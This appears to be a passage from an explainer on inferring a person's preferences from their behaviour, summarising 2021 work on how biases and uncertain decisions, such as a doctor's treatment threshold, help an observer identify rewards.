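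Biases can help an observer for a similar reason. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person stands near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes in opposite directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from the move which one that is. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer has to know that the person is optimistic, because otherwise the move could look like a mistake or a liking for danger.

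A difficult decision can also be more informative than an easy one. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) examines single yes-or-no decisions in which a person weighs two kinds of mistake against each other. Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever the probability of illness is above some threshold, which reflects how bad the doctor considers a missed illness compared with an unnecessary treatment. If every patient is clearly ill or clearly healthy, all thresholds lead to the same decisions, so an observer needs doubtful cases to learn where the threshold lies. The paper proves that more uncertain problems make preferences easier to identify, and that under some conditions an observer can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

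In each of these examples, the person's behavior depends on the reward in a way the observer knows. If an employer always hires the third candidate, the decisions are not evidence about the employer's goal, because they would be the same for any goal. If the employer lowers l when candidates become rarer, or raises it when a bad hire becomes more costly, those adjustments are evidence about the goal, provided the observer knows how employers choose l.
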